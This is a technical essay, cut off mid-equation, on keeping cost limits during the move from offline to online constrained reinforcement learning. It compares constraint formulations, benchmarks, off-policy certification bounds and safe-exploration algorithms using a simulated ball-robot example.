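# Keeping Safety Constraints When Reinforcement Learning Moves from Offline to Online

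## Constrained reinforcement learning and the move from logged data to live learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as collisions, and requires the agent to keep the total below a limit. The agent can first learn without acting, from a log of what earlier controllers did, and then continue learning live. Whether the cost stays under the limit during that change remains an open question. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) listed safe online adaptation after offline training among the field's unsolved problems.

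### The constrained problem

In the BallCircle task from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a simulated ball-shaped robot has to travel around a circle. One run, called an episode, lasts up to 250 time steps. At every step the robot is in some state (roughly, its position and speed) and takes an action, a push of some strength in some direction. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions; in practice it is a neural network. The reward grows with the robot's speed and its closeness to the edge of the circle. Two boundary lines mark off a safe zone, and for simplicity we assume that each time step outside it adds 1 unit of cost. The episode cost is the total over the run, and the limit in this example is 20. Reward and cost conflict in this task. When Gronauer trained an algorithm that ignored cost, it finished at about 80 units per episode,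 against the task's default limit of 25.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, although this would be simpler than setting a limit. Nobody can work out beforehand which rate corresponds to "at most 20 units". The robot learns to cross the lines if the rate is too low, and may learn nothing if it is too high. A fixed rate also does nothing to ensure safety during training, even where the finished policy behaves well. Finally, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which a further drop in cost brings no useful gain, and a limit captures that point in a way that a penalty does not.

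The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit $d$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

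The expected cost is an average over random outcomes, so a policy whose cost is 0 in half its episodes and 40 in the other half just meets the limit of $d=20$.

Methods differ in how they total the cost of an episode. Liu and colleagues sum it without discounting. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, and multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so that later events count less. With $\gamma=0.99$, twenty steps outside the zone at the start of the ball's episode add about 18 to the discounted total, while the same twenty steps at the end add less than 2. A discounted estimate therefore cannot be compared directly with a limit of 20 units per episode, although both are called cost.

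Most algorithms turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[\,J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\,\big].$$

The inner minimum enforces the constraint. If a policy's cost exceeds $d$, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the bracket arbitrarily low, so no such policy can be the maximum. If the cost is below $d$, the minimising $\lambda$ is zero and only reward counts. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ is kept from falling below zero. With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=20$, a ball averaging 35 units of cost raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and one averaging 12 lowers it by 0.08.

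Chen and colleagues write the minimum on the outside and the maximum on the inside. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) show that solving that version also solves the original problem if the learner may randomise over whole policies and at least one available policy has a cost strictly below the limit. This guarantee does not cover a single neural network trained by gradient steps. The equivalence also applies only to the solution, so it does not bound the costs the agent incurs before reaching it.

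### Critics, and the algorithm most experiments use

The algorithm has to estimate both totals, and it does so with critics. A reward critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. A cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Training pulls the cost critic towards the target

$$c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the cost just observed, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step. That makes learning efficient, and it also means that an error at one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

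Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, or SAC-Lag, puts these pieces together, and it is the online learner in most experiments on the transition from logs to live learning. It keeps a policy network (the actor), a reward critic, a cost critic, the multiplier, and a buffer of past experience from which it draws training batches. The actor adjusts itself to minimise the average of

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\,|\,s)-\big(Q(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\big).$$

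The bracketed part is predicted reward minus weighted predicted cost. The term with $\alpha$ favours randomness, so the policy keeps trying alternatives instead of settling early on one action. Measured costs affect the actor only through $Q_c$ and $\lambda$. If the cost critic predicts little cost for a dangerous push, or if $\lambda$ is close to zero, nothing else in the update discourages the push.

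### Learning from logs

In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and collects no new ones. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. The controller that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. It may be a person, an older program or a mixture of several, and the agent usually has no information about which.

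Suppose that in every logged run, whenever the ball came close to a boundary line, the behaviour policy pushed it gently inwards. The new policy might instead choose a hard push along the line. This is an out-of-distribution action, one unlike those logged for similar states. The cost critic will still estimate its cost, because a neural network gives an output for any input, but there is no logged data to check the estimate against. The actor also searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to find those whose reward the critics overestimate or whose cost they underestimate. A robot learning live would try the push, cross the line and correct its estimate, but offline the error remains, and the target above spreads it to the estimates for earlier states.

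Offline methods are pessimistic, treating unfamiliar actions as bad until shown otherwise. One way to do this is to keep the policy close to the logged actions. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) does so in its offline stage by maximising $Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the action in the log. Another way is to alter the critics. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which Chen and colleagues use for offline training, generates unfamiliar actions with a separate model and trains the cost critic to assign them high costs. It then counts reward only from actions whose predicted cost is under a threshold.

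The right amount of pessimism is hard to choose, and a cost limit makes it harder. Liu and colleagues point out that a small bias in a reward critic seldom matters much in ordinary offline learning. With a cost threshold, however, a critic that slightly underestimates cost can almost remove the safety penalty, and one that overestimates it can leave the agent doing almost nothing. They found both failures in the same algorithm, CPQ. Its cost was more than twelve times the limit in one task where a simulated car must press buttons, while in simulated driving it incurred almost no cost but earned almost no reward.

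### The test suites

Nearly all of this work uses a few shared simulation suites. One of them, Gronauer's Bullet Safety Gym, has a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" as its robots. In its Circle tasks, the robot incurs a cost for leaving the safe zone. In its Run tasks, it incurs a cost for leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed threshold. Gronauer judged safety only at the end of training and disregarded earlier violations. This is sensible for policies that finish training before they leave the simulator, but awkward for studying the move from offline to online learning.

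*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the older Safety Gym of Ray and colleagues. Its robots navigate cluttered floors and incur a cost when they enter a hazard area, touch a pillar or disturb a fragile vase. A separate group of tasks limits speed. In the original Safety Gym, a step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1 by default and any other step had a cost of 0, so an episode cost of 20 meant 20 steps with unsafe contact.

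A safety limit reduces reward much more in some tasks than in others. In BallCircle, Gronauer's best constrained algorithm stayed within the limit and earned 96% of the unconstrained algorithm's reward. Ray and colleagues added a multiplier to PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm. Across the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, the modified version ended training with under 3% of plain PPO's normalised excess cost and 24% of its reward.

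Offline work usually takes its logs from DSRL, a collection that Liu and colleagues published. It holds more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks, drawn from the two suites above and from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Liu and colleagues trained many policies with online safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the results, and thinned out episodes that resembled one another in reward and cost. The behaviour policy is therefore a deliberately varied mixture of policies, some of which break any given limit. A log from a single working factory robot would probably cover much less. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard limits as 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium. Chen and colleagues use 20 for BallCircle.

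### How good offline policies have become

According to Chemingui and colleagues, methods that learn a multiplier from logged data tend to oscillate or produce policies that earn almost no reward, because the policy, critics and multiplier keep adjusting to one another without new data to correct them. Instead of adjusting the multiplier continuously, they use a simple algorithm to choose among a few fixed values. Two values were enough to match or beat earlier methods.

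By late 2026, the best offline methods stayed within the limits on the standard benchmark. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence model to propose actions and used critics to predict each action's reward and cost. From the actions whose predicted cost was within budget, their method chose the one with the highest predicted reward. With a limit of 10, average cost stayed below the limit on all 38 tasks, while each of the eight comparison methods exceeded it on at least one. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also met the limits on every task they evaluated. Their method optimizes for reward only in states where it estimates that the agent can still avoid all future violations. In other states, it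 acts to reduce violations.

These are real advances, but they have limitations. Each figure from Hu and colleagues is an average over 20 test episodes and three training runs, and several are at 0.98 or 0.99 of the limit. They also chose between configurations using the reward and cost measured in the simulator, which is impossible with only logged data. On three of the four button-pressing tasks, the policy kept to the limit but was useless, with a normalised reward below zero on a scale where zero is the lowest return on record for the task.

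### Why go online, and what can go wrong

That last result is one reason to continue with live learning. A policy that must stay near its logs can do little about situations the logs lack, and Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to collect data that cover every situation a robot will meet. The ball may face a stretch of floor, or a speed, that no logged run included. But starting live learning from scratch can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* page gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random in its first hours of training, with people working nearby. Starting from an offline policy, called a warm start, should avoid the flailing and need fewer live episodes. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) describes a robot manipulation system that takes both its policy and its value network from offline training, then fine-tunes them by acting.

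Live learning has to try actions missing from the logs, and the cost estimates for those actions are based on the least data. Designers also tend to remove the pessimism when live learning begins. The robot-control work that kept its policy close to the logged actions drops that term when fine-tuning starts because it may hinder adaptation. It then relies on an ordinary online algorithm, and such algorithms can also violate safety limits. Gronauer found that costs in the Run tasks overshot the limit within a few policy updates, and that none of the five algorithms tested completed training without violations. Those runs started from untrained networks, so they don't show how much a warm start would help.

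A warm start can also fail by making the policy too cautious. Chen and colleagues initialized a standard online algorithm with an unchanged offline policy and its critics for BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20. The cost stayed far below the limit for a long time, but the reward hardly improved, and the robot did worse than one that had learned from scratch. This happened because the inherited cost critic assigned high costs to unfamiliar actions, so the policy avoided them.

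## What it means to satisfy a cost limit while learning

Suppose the ball-shaped robot starts live learning with a cost limit of 20 and runs 100 episodes. In the first ten, it tries pushes that don't appear in the logs, and each episode costs 90. The other ninety cost 10 each. The mean cost of this "early-spike run" is 18, so the robot kept to its limit on average, but each of the first ten episodes cost more than four times the limit.

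Both descriptions are correct, because a limit can apply to the final policy, every policy during learning, single episodes, single steps, or the total harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways of writing the constraint. Whether the constraint has to hold during training is a further choice.

### Five requirements

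We number the live episodes $k=1,\dots,K$. In episode $k$ the agent runs the policy $\pi_k$, whose expected cost is $J_c(\pi_k)$, and incurs cost $C_k$. For the early-spike run, we assume that each episode's cost equals its policy's expected cost, so the early policies have an expected cost of 90 and the later ones 10.

The least demanding requirement concerns only the last policy:

$$J_c(\pi_K)\le d .$$

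The early-spike run passes, since it ends at 10. It fails if the limit covers every policy that the agent used:

$$J_c(\pi_k)\le d\quad\text{for every }k .$$

Expected costs leave single episodes free to vary. A requirement on the episodes themselves is

$$\Pr\big(C_k\le d\ \text{for every }k\big)=1 ,$$

which means that no amount of bad luck may push any episode above 20. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study this kind of limit for a single policy. The user sets a damage budget, and no run may exceed it.

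For some harms a budget makes no sense. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One wrong release is an irreversible failure. Here the limit applies to every step:

$$c_{k,t}\le w\quad\text{for every episode }k\text{ and step }t ,$$

where $w$ is the most that one step may cost. A step in the ball's task costs 0 or 1, so the only useful value of $w$ is 0, and the ball must never leave the zone. A weaker version tolerates a small probability $\delta$ of failure and asks that each episode be free of unsafe steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.

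The remaining requirement allows violations but limits their sum. Excess cost is the amount by which a cost exceeds the limit, or zero if the cost is below it. Over the whole of learning it adds up to

$$E_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;C_k-d).$$

For the early-spike run this is $10\times 70=700$. An engineer might set a fixed allowance for $E_K$. Theorists usually replace $C_k$ with $J_c(\pi_k)$ and call the total small if it grows more slowly than $K$, so that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

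### Which requirements imply which

A robot that never incurs any cost meets all the other requirements too. If every episode is certain to stay within the limit, every policy's expected cost is also within it, because a quantity that never exceeds 20 cannot average more than 20. The total excess is then zero. If every policy is within the limit, the last one is too. None of these implications holds in reverse.

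A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still incur a very high cost in some episodes. For example, suppose a robot runs one policy throughout, which this section calls the rare-skid policy. In 96% of episodes, the robot stays inside the zone and incurs no cost. In the other 4%, it skids out at the start and never gets back, incurring a cost of 1 at each of the 250 steps. The policy's expected cost is 10, half the limit.

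| | Early-spike run | Rare-skid policy, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 18 | 10 expected |
| Last policy within 20? | Yes | Yes |
| Every policy within 20? | No, ten at 90 | Yes |
| Every episode within 20? | No, ten above | No, about four above |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | None | About 96 |
| Total excess over episodes | 700 | About 920 |
| Highest episode cost | 90 | 250 |

The rare-skid policy satisfies both requirements on expected cost but still does more excess harm than the early spike. Its excess is zero when computed from expected costs. A tester who runs the policy 20 times has a 44% chance of seeing no skid and so recording a mean cost of zero.

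It also satisfies the probabilistic version of step safety for $\delta=0.05$, because 96% of its episodes are clean. The later policies of the early-spike run have the same expected cost of 10 but no clean episodes. So the same two policies can rank differently under a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of failure.

The probability of at least one unsafe step is, however, never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, and Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a limit on the expected number can substitute for a limit on the probability. Keeping the risk to 5% this way requires a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode. A limit of 20 guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The substitute is also stricter than necessary, as the rare-skid policy meets the 5% risk limit with an expected cost 200 times this limit. Mestres, Gabbita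 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless used a version of it to train policies for a humanoid robot and a drone. Imposing the probability limit directly tended to stall learning, possibly because a signal that only records whether an episode contained a violation is sparse.

A limit on every episode is also difficult because the agent has to track how much damage it has done. In an example from Castellano and colleagues, the agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a budget of 20, the best plan is to go left 20 times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, so it can guarantee staying within budget only by going right immediately. Under a limit on expected damage, it could go left with probability 20/21 each time. Damage would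 average exactly 20, but about 36% of episodes would exceed the budget.

The remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state. Wachi and colleagues show that this turns an episode limit into a step limit that changes as cost accumulates. If the episode limit is 20 and the agent has already incurred 15, the next step may cost at most 5. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to offline-to-online learning. Its formal constraint is still on expected cost, but its agent tracks the episode's remaining budget when choosing an action.

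### How later caution cancels earlier harm

Total excess is easy to confuse with the signed sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

which lacks the maximum with zero. For the early-spike run the signed sum is $700-900=-200$, or $-2$ per episode, which just restates that 18 is 2 less than 20. Each of the ninety cautious episodes contributes $-10$, and together they more than cancel the early violations. In the excess sum they contribute nothing. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, drew attention to this cancellation of errors. A bound on excess implies a bound on the signed sum, they noted, but not the other way round.

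The longer a run continues, the less its early harm affects the average. The running mean of the early-spike run falls to 20 at episode 80. If the robot continued at 10 per episode, the mean would fall to 10.8 after 1,000 episodes, but the excess would still be 700.

Cancellation can also occur repeatedly within a run. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can alternate between policies that are too costly and policies that are too cautious, so its signed violations sum to zero even though it violates the limit in every second episode. In their test on a randomly generated problem with five states and five actions, a standard multiplier method kept swinging above and below its limit, so its average violation shrank while its total excess kept growing. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller.

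Müller and colleagues proved that the total excess of a damped version grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) lowers this bound to about $\sqrt K$. Both bounds describe long-run growth, so they allow a total excess of 700 that arises entirely in the first ten live episodes. For the transition, the size of the total therefore matters more than its growth rate.

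The total excess cost does not show whether violations were few and severe or many and slight. With a limit of 20, ten episodes at a cost of 90 and 700 episodes at a cost of 21 both have a total excess of 700, but few people would consider them equivalent. A fair account of a transition therefore also needs the number of episodes above the limit and the highest cost among them.

### Fuel and collisions

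The signed sum is the right measure when lower costs later can offset higher costs earlier. Suppose the cost is litres of fuel and a depot holds 2,000 litres for the 100 episodes. The early-spike run uses 1,800 litres, so it never runs out. The order of use can still matter, for example if the depot starts empty and receives 20 litres before each episode. The robot is then 700 litres short after ten episodes.

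A collision is different because, as Müller and colleagues put it, driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having hit a wall. Excess cost accounts for this, since a low-cost episode cannot offset an earlier violation. But if a single collision is unacceptable, counting only the excess above 20 is too lenient because it ignores the first 20 units. The limit should then be zero, which makes the excess equal to the total cost.

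Ray and colleagues argue for counting all cost, regardless of the limit. They measure safety in training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps, because equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. The argument has some merit, since the 1,100 units that the early-spike run incurs below the limit are also steps outside the safe zone. But they concede that a very long run can average away early harm, and that a run with violent swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The early-spike run has a rate of 0.072 per step, the same as a robot that incurs a cost of 18 in every episode and never violates the limit. The cost rate is therefore a poor measure of safety during the transition, where the harm in question is an early spike.

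### Learning to be safe and learning safely

An agent learns to be safe if its final policy keeps to the cost limit, and it learns safely if it keeps to the limit during training. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to describe offline training as learning to be safe. Learning safely is trivial offline, because an agent that does not act cannot collide with anything. Wachi and colleagues accordingly classify offline algorithms as safe during training, a label that stops applying at the first live episode. CPQ, the pessimistic offline method described earlier, gets this label but no guarantee for the policy it produces.

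There is a good case for judging only the final policy. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning come from simulators, where a crash only wastes some computing time. Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation and then put the finished policies on the real humanoid and drone, so no physical robot had to run the early, clumsy policies. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that leave exploration unrestricted can learn efficiently, while methods that keep every intermediate policy safe tend to be more conservative and often need considerable prior knowledge of the environment. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) also describes an apparent conflict between safety and learning, because an agent seems to have to visit unsafe states to learn what is unsafe. It can visit those states freely in a simulator.

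All of this depends on having a good enough simulator. Ray and colleagues expect that simulators will often not be good enough for very complex systems or for tasks centred on interaction with people, so training will move into the real world. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also distinguishes systems with accurate simulations from the many others that need safety during training.

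I think the reply is decisive for offline-to-online learning.

The agent fine-tunes in the real world because it needs experience that its logs do not contain. If a simulator could supply that experience, the agent could fine-tune there, and nobody would have to accept real violations. Most published experiments do run in simulators, but the simulator stands in for the real world, so a simulated collision during fine-tuning represents a real one.

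A robot that keeps learning while in use may never have a final policy, so someone has to choose when to judge its current one. The result can depend on that choice. Ten episodes into the early-spike run, the latest policy has a cost of 90 and exceeds the limit. One episode later, the latest policy has a cost of 10 and passes, even though the run still includes the same ten violations.

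## What logged data can guarantee before live learning begins

An agent that has trained on logs knows something about costs before its first live episode, which suggests an argument that it can start safe and stay safe. The argument has four premises:

1. From the logs, the agent can certify an upper bound on the starting policy's expected cost, with high confidence.
2. This bound lies strictly below the limit.
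3. The agent can bound the expected cost of each later policy before running it, and runs only policies whose bound is within the limit.
4. The probabilities of error in all these bounds add up to a small number.

If the premises are true, with high probability every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. Single episodes may still exceed it, as the rare-skid policy's did. The logic is sound, so any weakness is in the premises, which can fail if the logs lack relevant actions, the environment has changed since the logging, or a neural network cannot represent the true costs.

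### Certifying the starting policy

The easiest policy to certify is the one that produced the logs. Suppose that one controller generated $n$ independent logged episodes, and that the ball always starts far enough inside the safe zone to need 50 steps to reach a boundary line. A 250-step episode then costs between 0 and 200. If the mean logged cost is $\bar C$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

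$$J_c(\pi)\le \bar C+200\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a mean of 10 and 95% confidence, 1,000 episodes certify an expected cost of at most 17.7, and about 60,000 episodes certify 11.

Offline training normally produces a policy that differs from the logged controller. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, certify such a policy by importance sampling, which reweights the logged episodes. An episode that the new policy $\pi$ is twice as likely to produce as the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ counts double. In general, an episode with total reward $R$ and $T$ steps contributes

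$$R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\,|\,s_t)} .$$

The average of these terms is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's reward, provided that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. But each weight is a product over the steps of an episode, so it can become very large when episodes are long. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the behaviour policy to take each logged action, the weight is 6.7 after 20 steps and about 22 billion after 250. A few episodes with very large weights can then dominate the average.

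Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted rewards at a threshold. A cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They tested this on 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a small control problem, with 20 steps per episode and rewards scaled between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191. The capped method gave a lower bound of 0.154 with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gave a useless bound of about minus 5.8 million. In a simulated advertising task, also with 20 steps per episode, the capped method needed 2 million episodes to certify that a new policy was better than the old one.

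These are lower bounds on reward, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound on cost. Reweighting the costs directly would underestimate the cost, because unlogged actions add nothing to the estimate. A simple remedy is to apply the method to $200-C$, the amount by which an episode's cost falls short of the worst case. An episode with an unlogged action then counts as if it cost the full 200. This is safe but strict, because if the new policy takes an unlogged action in more than 10% of its episodes, the certified cost will be above 20 however many logs there are.

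Like importance sampling in general, the method also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities (*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, 2020). The owner of a mixed log rarely has them. In *CoinDICE* (2020), Dai, Nachum and colleagues prove the validity of confidence intervals that do not need these probabilities. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that exact importance-sampling bounds need too much data for robotics, though approximate bounds need less. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh found that a resampling method could support improvements after as few as 50 episodes, but its true error rate may exceed the stated $\delta$.

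Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, avoid the product of ratios. Their method, fitted Q evaluation, repeatedly trains a cost critic for one fixed policy on the logs, with the usual target. They prove that, under two assumptions, the estimated cost approaches the true discounted cost as the number of logged transitions grows.

One assumption is that the coverage constant $\beta$ is finite. It measures how much more often any sequence of policies could reach a state and action than that pair appears in the log. If some policy could make a hard push along the line but the log contains none, $\beta$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Even a finite $\beta$ can be very large, and Le and colleagues cite a problem in which the method needs exponentially many samples.

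The other assumption about function approximation is that the network can exactly represent the expected values of any new targets the procedure computes. Le and colleagues allow for some error in this representation when they analyze the critic alone, but they assume zero error in the guarantee for the learned policy. They add that nobody can estimate this error in general. An engineer with a neural cost critic therefore has a guarantee that depends on a quantity they cannot determine from the logs.

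On a car-racing task with image inputs, the method's cost estimates were much more accurate than those of importance sampling and related methods. The learned policy also met limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre, each set at 75% of the level reached by a policy trained without them.

All of these methods assume that live episodes follow the same probabilities as logged ones. Thomas and colleagues warn in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. For example, if someone polishes the floor after logging ends, a certificate based on 60,000 logged episodes applies only to the unpolished floor.

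### A margin below the limit

The policy learned by Le and colleagues' algorithm comes with a guarantee of the form

$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le d+\text{slack}.$$

Part of the slack comes from stopping the optimization early and capping the multiplier. The rest is estimation error, multiplied by $\sqrt{\beta}$ and by a discount-dependent factor of about 1,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the cost is at most slightly above the limit, but the argument requires it to be strictly below. Training with a tighter limit could fix this, but choosing that limit requires knowing the size of the slack, and therefore $\beta$.

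Offline benchmarks take the policies that stay within the cost limit and rank them by reward, so a good method incurs nearly all the cost it is allowed, as Hu and colleagues' method did on several tasks. That is fine for a policy that will never change, but it leaves almost no margin for the cost that exploration may add once live learning begins.

### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose again that the log contains no hard push along a boundary line. The log is then compatible with two worlds: one where the hard push makes the robot faster and does no harm, and one where it sends the robot out of the zone for the remaining 200 steps.

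The behaviour policy never makes the push, so both worlds produce any given log with the same probability. An algorithm chooses its actions using only the log and its own random numbers, so it must try the push in its first live episode with the same probability in both worlds. If that probability is above zero, the algorithm risks an episode cost of 200 in the costly world. If the algorithm doesn't try the push, it learns nothing about it, and the same reasoning applies to the next episode.

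So no algorithm can try the push and also guarantee that the episode stays within the limit. Even if the algorithm only has to stay within the limit in every episode with 95% probability, it can have at most a 5% chance of ever trying the push, including in the world where the push is harmless. Neither more logs from the same controller nor a better critic would change this. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) uses a related idea to prove a lower bound on the error of any estimate made from logs. The bound depends on the probability that a given set of actions never appears in the logs.

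Only information from outside the logs can rule out the possibility that the hard push is costly. An engineer may know that the motor is too weak to push the ball out of the zone, or that cost changes only gradually with the strength of the push. Using a neural network that predicts similar costs for similar pushes involves a similar assumption about gradual change, but nothing in the logs confirms that it holds for the hard push.

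### What a limit on expected cost still permits

A limit on expected cost is less strict, and here the margin becomes useful. Suppose the agent has a known policy with an expected cost of 11, and wants to test a policy that includes the push. Before each episode it draws a random number, runs the untested policy with probability $q$, and otherwise runs the known one. Even if the untested policy always costs 200, the expected cost stays within the limit of 20 as long as

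$$200q+11(1-q)\le 20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{20-11}{200-11}=\frac{9}{189}=\frac{1}{21}.$$

The agent may run the untested policy in about one episode in 21, knowing only its worst case. If 1,000 logged episodes had certified the known policy at only 17.7, the fraction would fall to about one in 80, so better certification speeds up exploration.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of mixture in a proof, combining the best policy with a known safe one. The mixture satisfies a limit on every policy only if the agent chooses between the two at random. If the agent instead ran the untested policy every 21st episode, that episode's policy would have an expected cost of 200 in the costly world.

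The harm would be about the same either way, so a limit on expected cost may guarantee little. In the costly world, 100 episodes of random mixing would include nearly five with a cost of 200. Their total excess would be about 860, compared with 700 for the early-spike run, even though every policy would satisfy the limit. An agent could and should stop after the first bad result. But if the costs are collisions, someone has to decide beforehand whether even one such episode is acceptable.

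### Bounding each later policy

Mixing treats an untested policy as the worst possible. To explore faster, the agent needs a tighter bound on each new policy's cost, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues give one for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy and counts how often it has taken each action in each state. It uses the counts to estimate costs and transition probabilities, then adds a penalty to each action's estimated cost. The penalty shrinks as the action's count grows. The algorithm runs only the safe policy until that policy's penalised cost is comfortably below the limit. After that, it chooses the most promising policy whose penalised cost is within the limit.

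With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost within the limit. The reward it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. These results are close to the conclusion of the four-premise argument, but the theorem assumes the first two premises, because the safe policy is an input. The agent does not need to know the safe policy's exact cost, only an upper bound on it that is below the limit.

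In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) prove a similar guarantee with probability at least $1-5\delta$, and argue that a known safe policy is necessary if the constraint must always hold. When they implemented OptPess-LP, its penalties were so large that it kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches. DOPE uses more optimistic estimates of how the environment behaves, so it explores sooner. In simulations of a three-state problem and a video-streaming buffer, no DOPE policy exceeded the limit on expected cost, while an algorithm without the penalties exceeded it substantially.

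DOPE initially runs only the safe policy, and the theoretical length of this phase grows with the inverse square of the margin. The safe policies in the experiments had a cost of 20% of the limit, leaving a margin of 80%. A policy at 98% of the limit would have a margin 40 times smaller, so the theoretical length would be 1,600 times greater.

Logs could shorten this phase. Both algorithms start with all counts at zero, but logs from the same environment contain the same kind of counts. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) studies how much offline data help online learning, measured by how far the final policy falls short of the best one and how much reward the agent loses while learning. Both measures concern reward, so improving either does not by itself limit costs during the transition.

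Liu, Zhou and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a safe policy exists and knows its constraint cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. Their second algorithm keeps total violation below a constant, however long learning continues. This total is a signed sum, so later episodes under the constraint limit offset earlier ones over it. They state that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes, so it gives little protection during the transition.

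The counting approach does not scale to the ball. If we divide the ball's positions and speeds into 1,000 cells, OptPess-LP multiplies its basic uncertainty by one plus the number of steps times the number of cells, or about 250,000. If the safe policy has a cost of 11 and the limit is 20, the agent would need more than 100 trillion visits to each typical combination of cell, action and time step before it could leave the safe policy. This figure comes from a cautious worst-case analysis. A sharper analysis would lower it, but it would still be too high for a real robot.

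Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed an algorithm for neural networks instead. CPO allows each update to change the policy's action probabilities only slightly, and estimates the effect on cost from episodes run with the current policy. If the update solves their optimization problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

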